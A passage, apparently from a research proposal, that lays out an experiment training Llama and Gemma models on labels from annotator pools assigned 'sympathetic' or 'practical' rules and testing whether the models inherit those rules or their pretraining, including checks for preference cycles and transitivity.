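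2. Train one pool of annotators to choose the more sympathetic reply and another to choose the more practical one. Form a third pool with 55% following the first rule and 45% the second. Repeat some pairs to check that people apply their rule reliably.
3. Have every pool label the same pairs. Train copies of a Llama model and a Gemma model on each set of labels with identical settings, and repeat the training several times to measure chance differences.
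4. Before and after training, ask each model to choose between new replies, many times and in both orders. Count cycles and test for strong stochastic transitivity.
5. Ask the annotators to judge the same new replies, including replies to unfamiliar kinds of request, and compare their choices with the model's.

The comparison in the last step should focus on pairs where the rules conflict. If the rules agree on 70% of the test pairs, a model that always follows the wrong rule will match its annotators 70% of the time. With 200 conflicting pairs, the developer could estimate to within about 7 percentage points how often a model follows each rule.

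If Llama and Gemma models both follow the rule of the pool they were trained on, the labels determine the standard. If models from the same family make similar choices regardless of the pool, pretraining matters more than the labels. A model trained on the mixed pool is harder to predict. It might follow the majority's rule, switch between rules from one answer to the next, or settle on a compromise that neither group would choose. Of these, only switching is likely to show up as incoherence.

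Assigned rules are simpler than the standards people hold for themselves, so success would show that training can pass on a clear rule, but not that it passes on ordinary annotators' own standards. The developer could then repeat the experiment with people whose own standards had stayed stable when they judged the same pairs twice.

A further version would use only training pairs on which the two rules agree. The sympathetic and practical pools would then produce identical datasets, just as Ana, Bashir and Carol gave identical labels when they all chose the warm reply. Models trained on the two datasets could differ only by chance, so training could not make each model follow its own pool's rule where the rules conflict. Their behaviour in those cases would come from pretraining and the training method, because the labels would not reflect the difference between the annotators' intentions.
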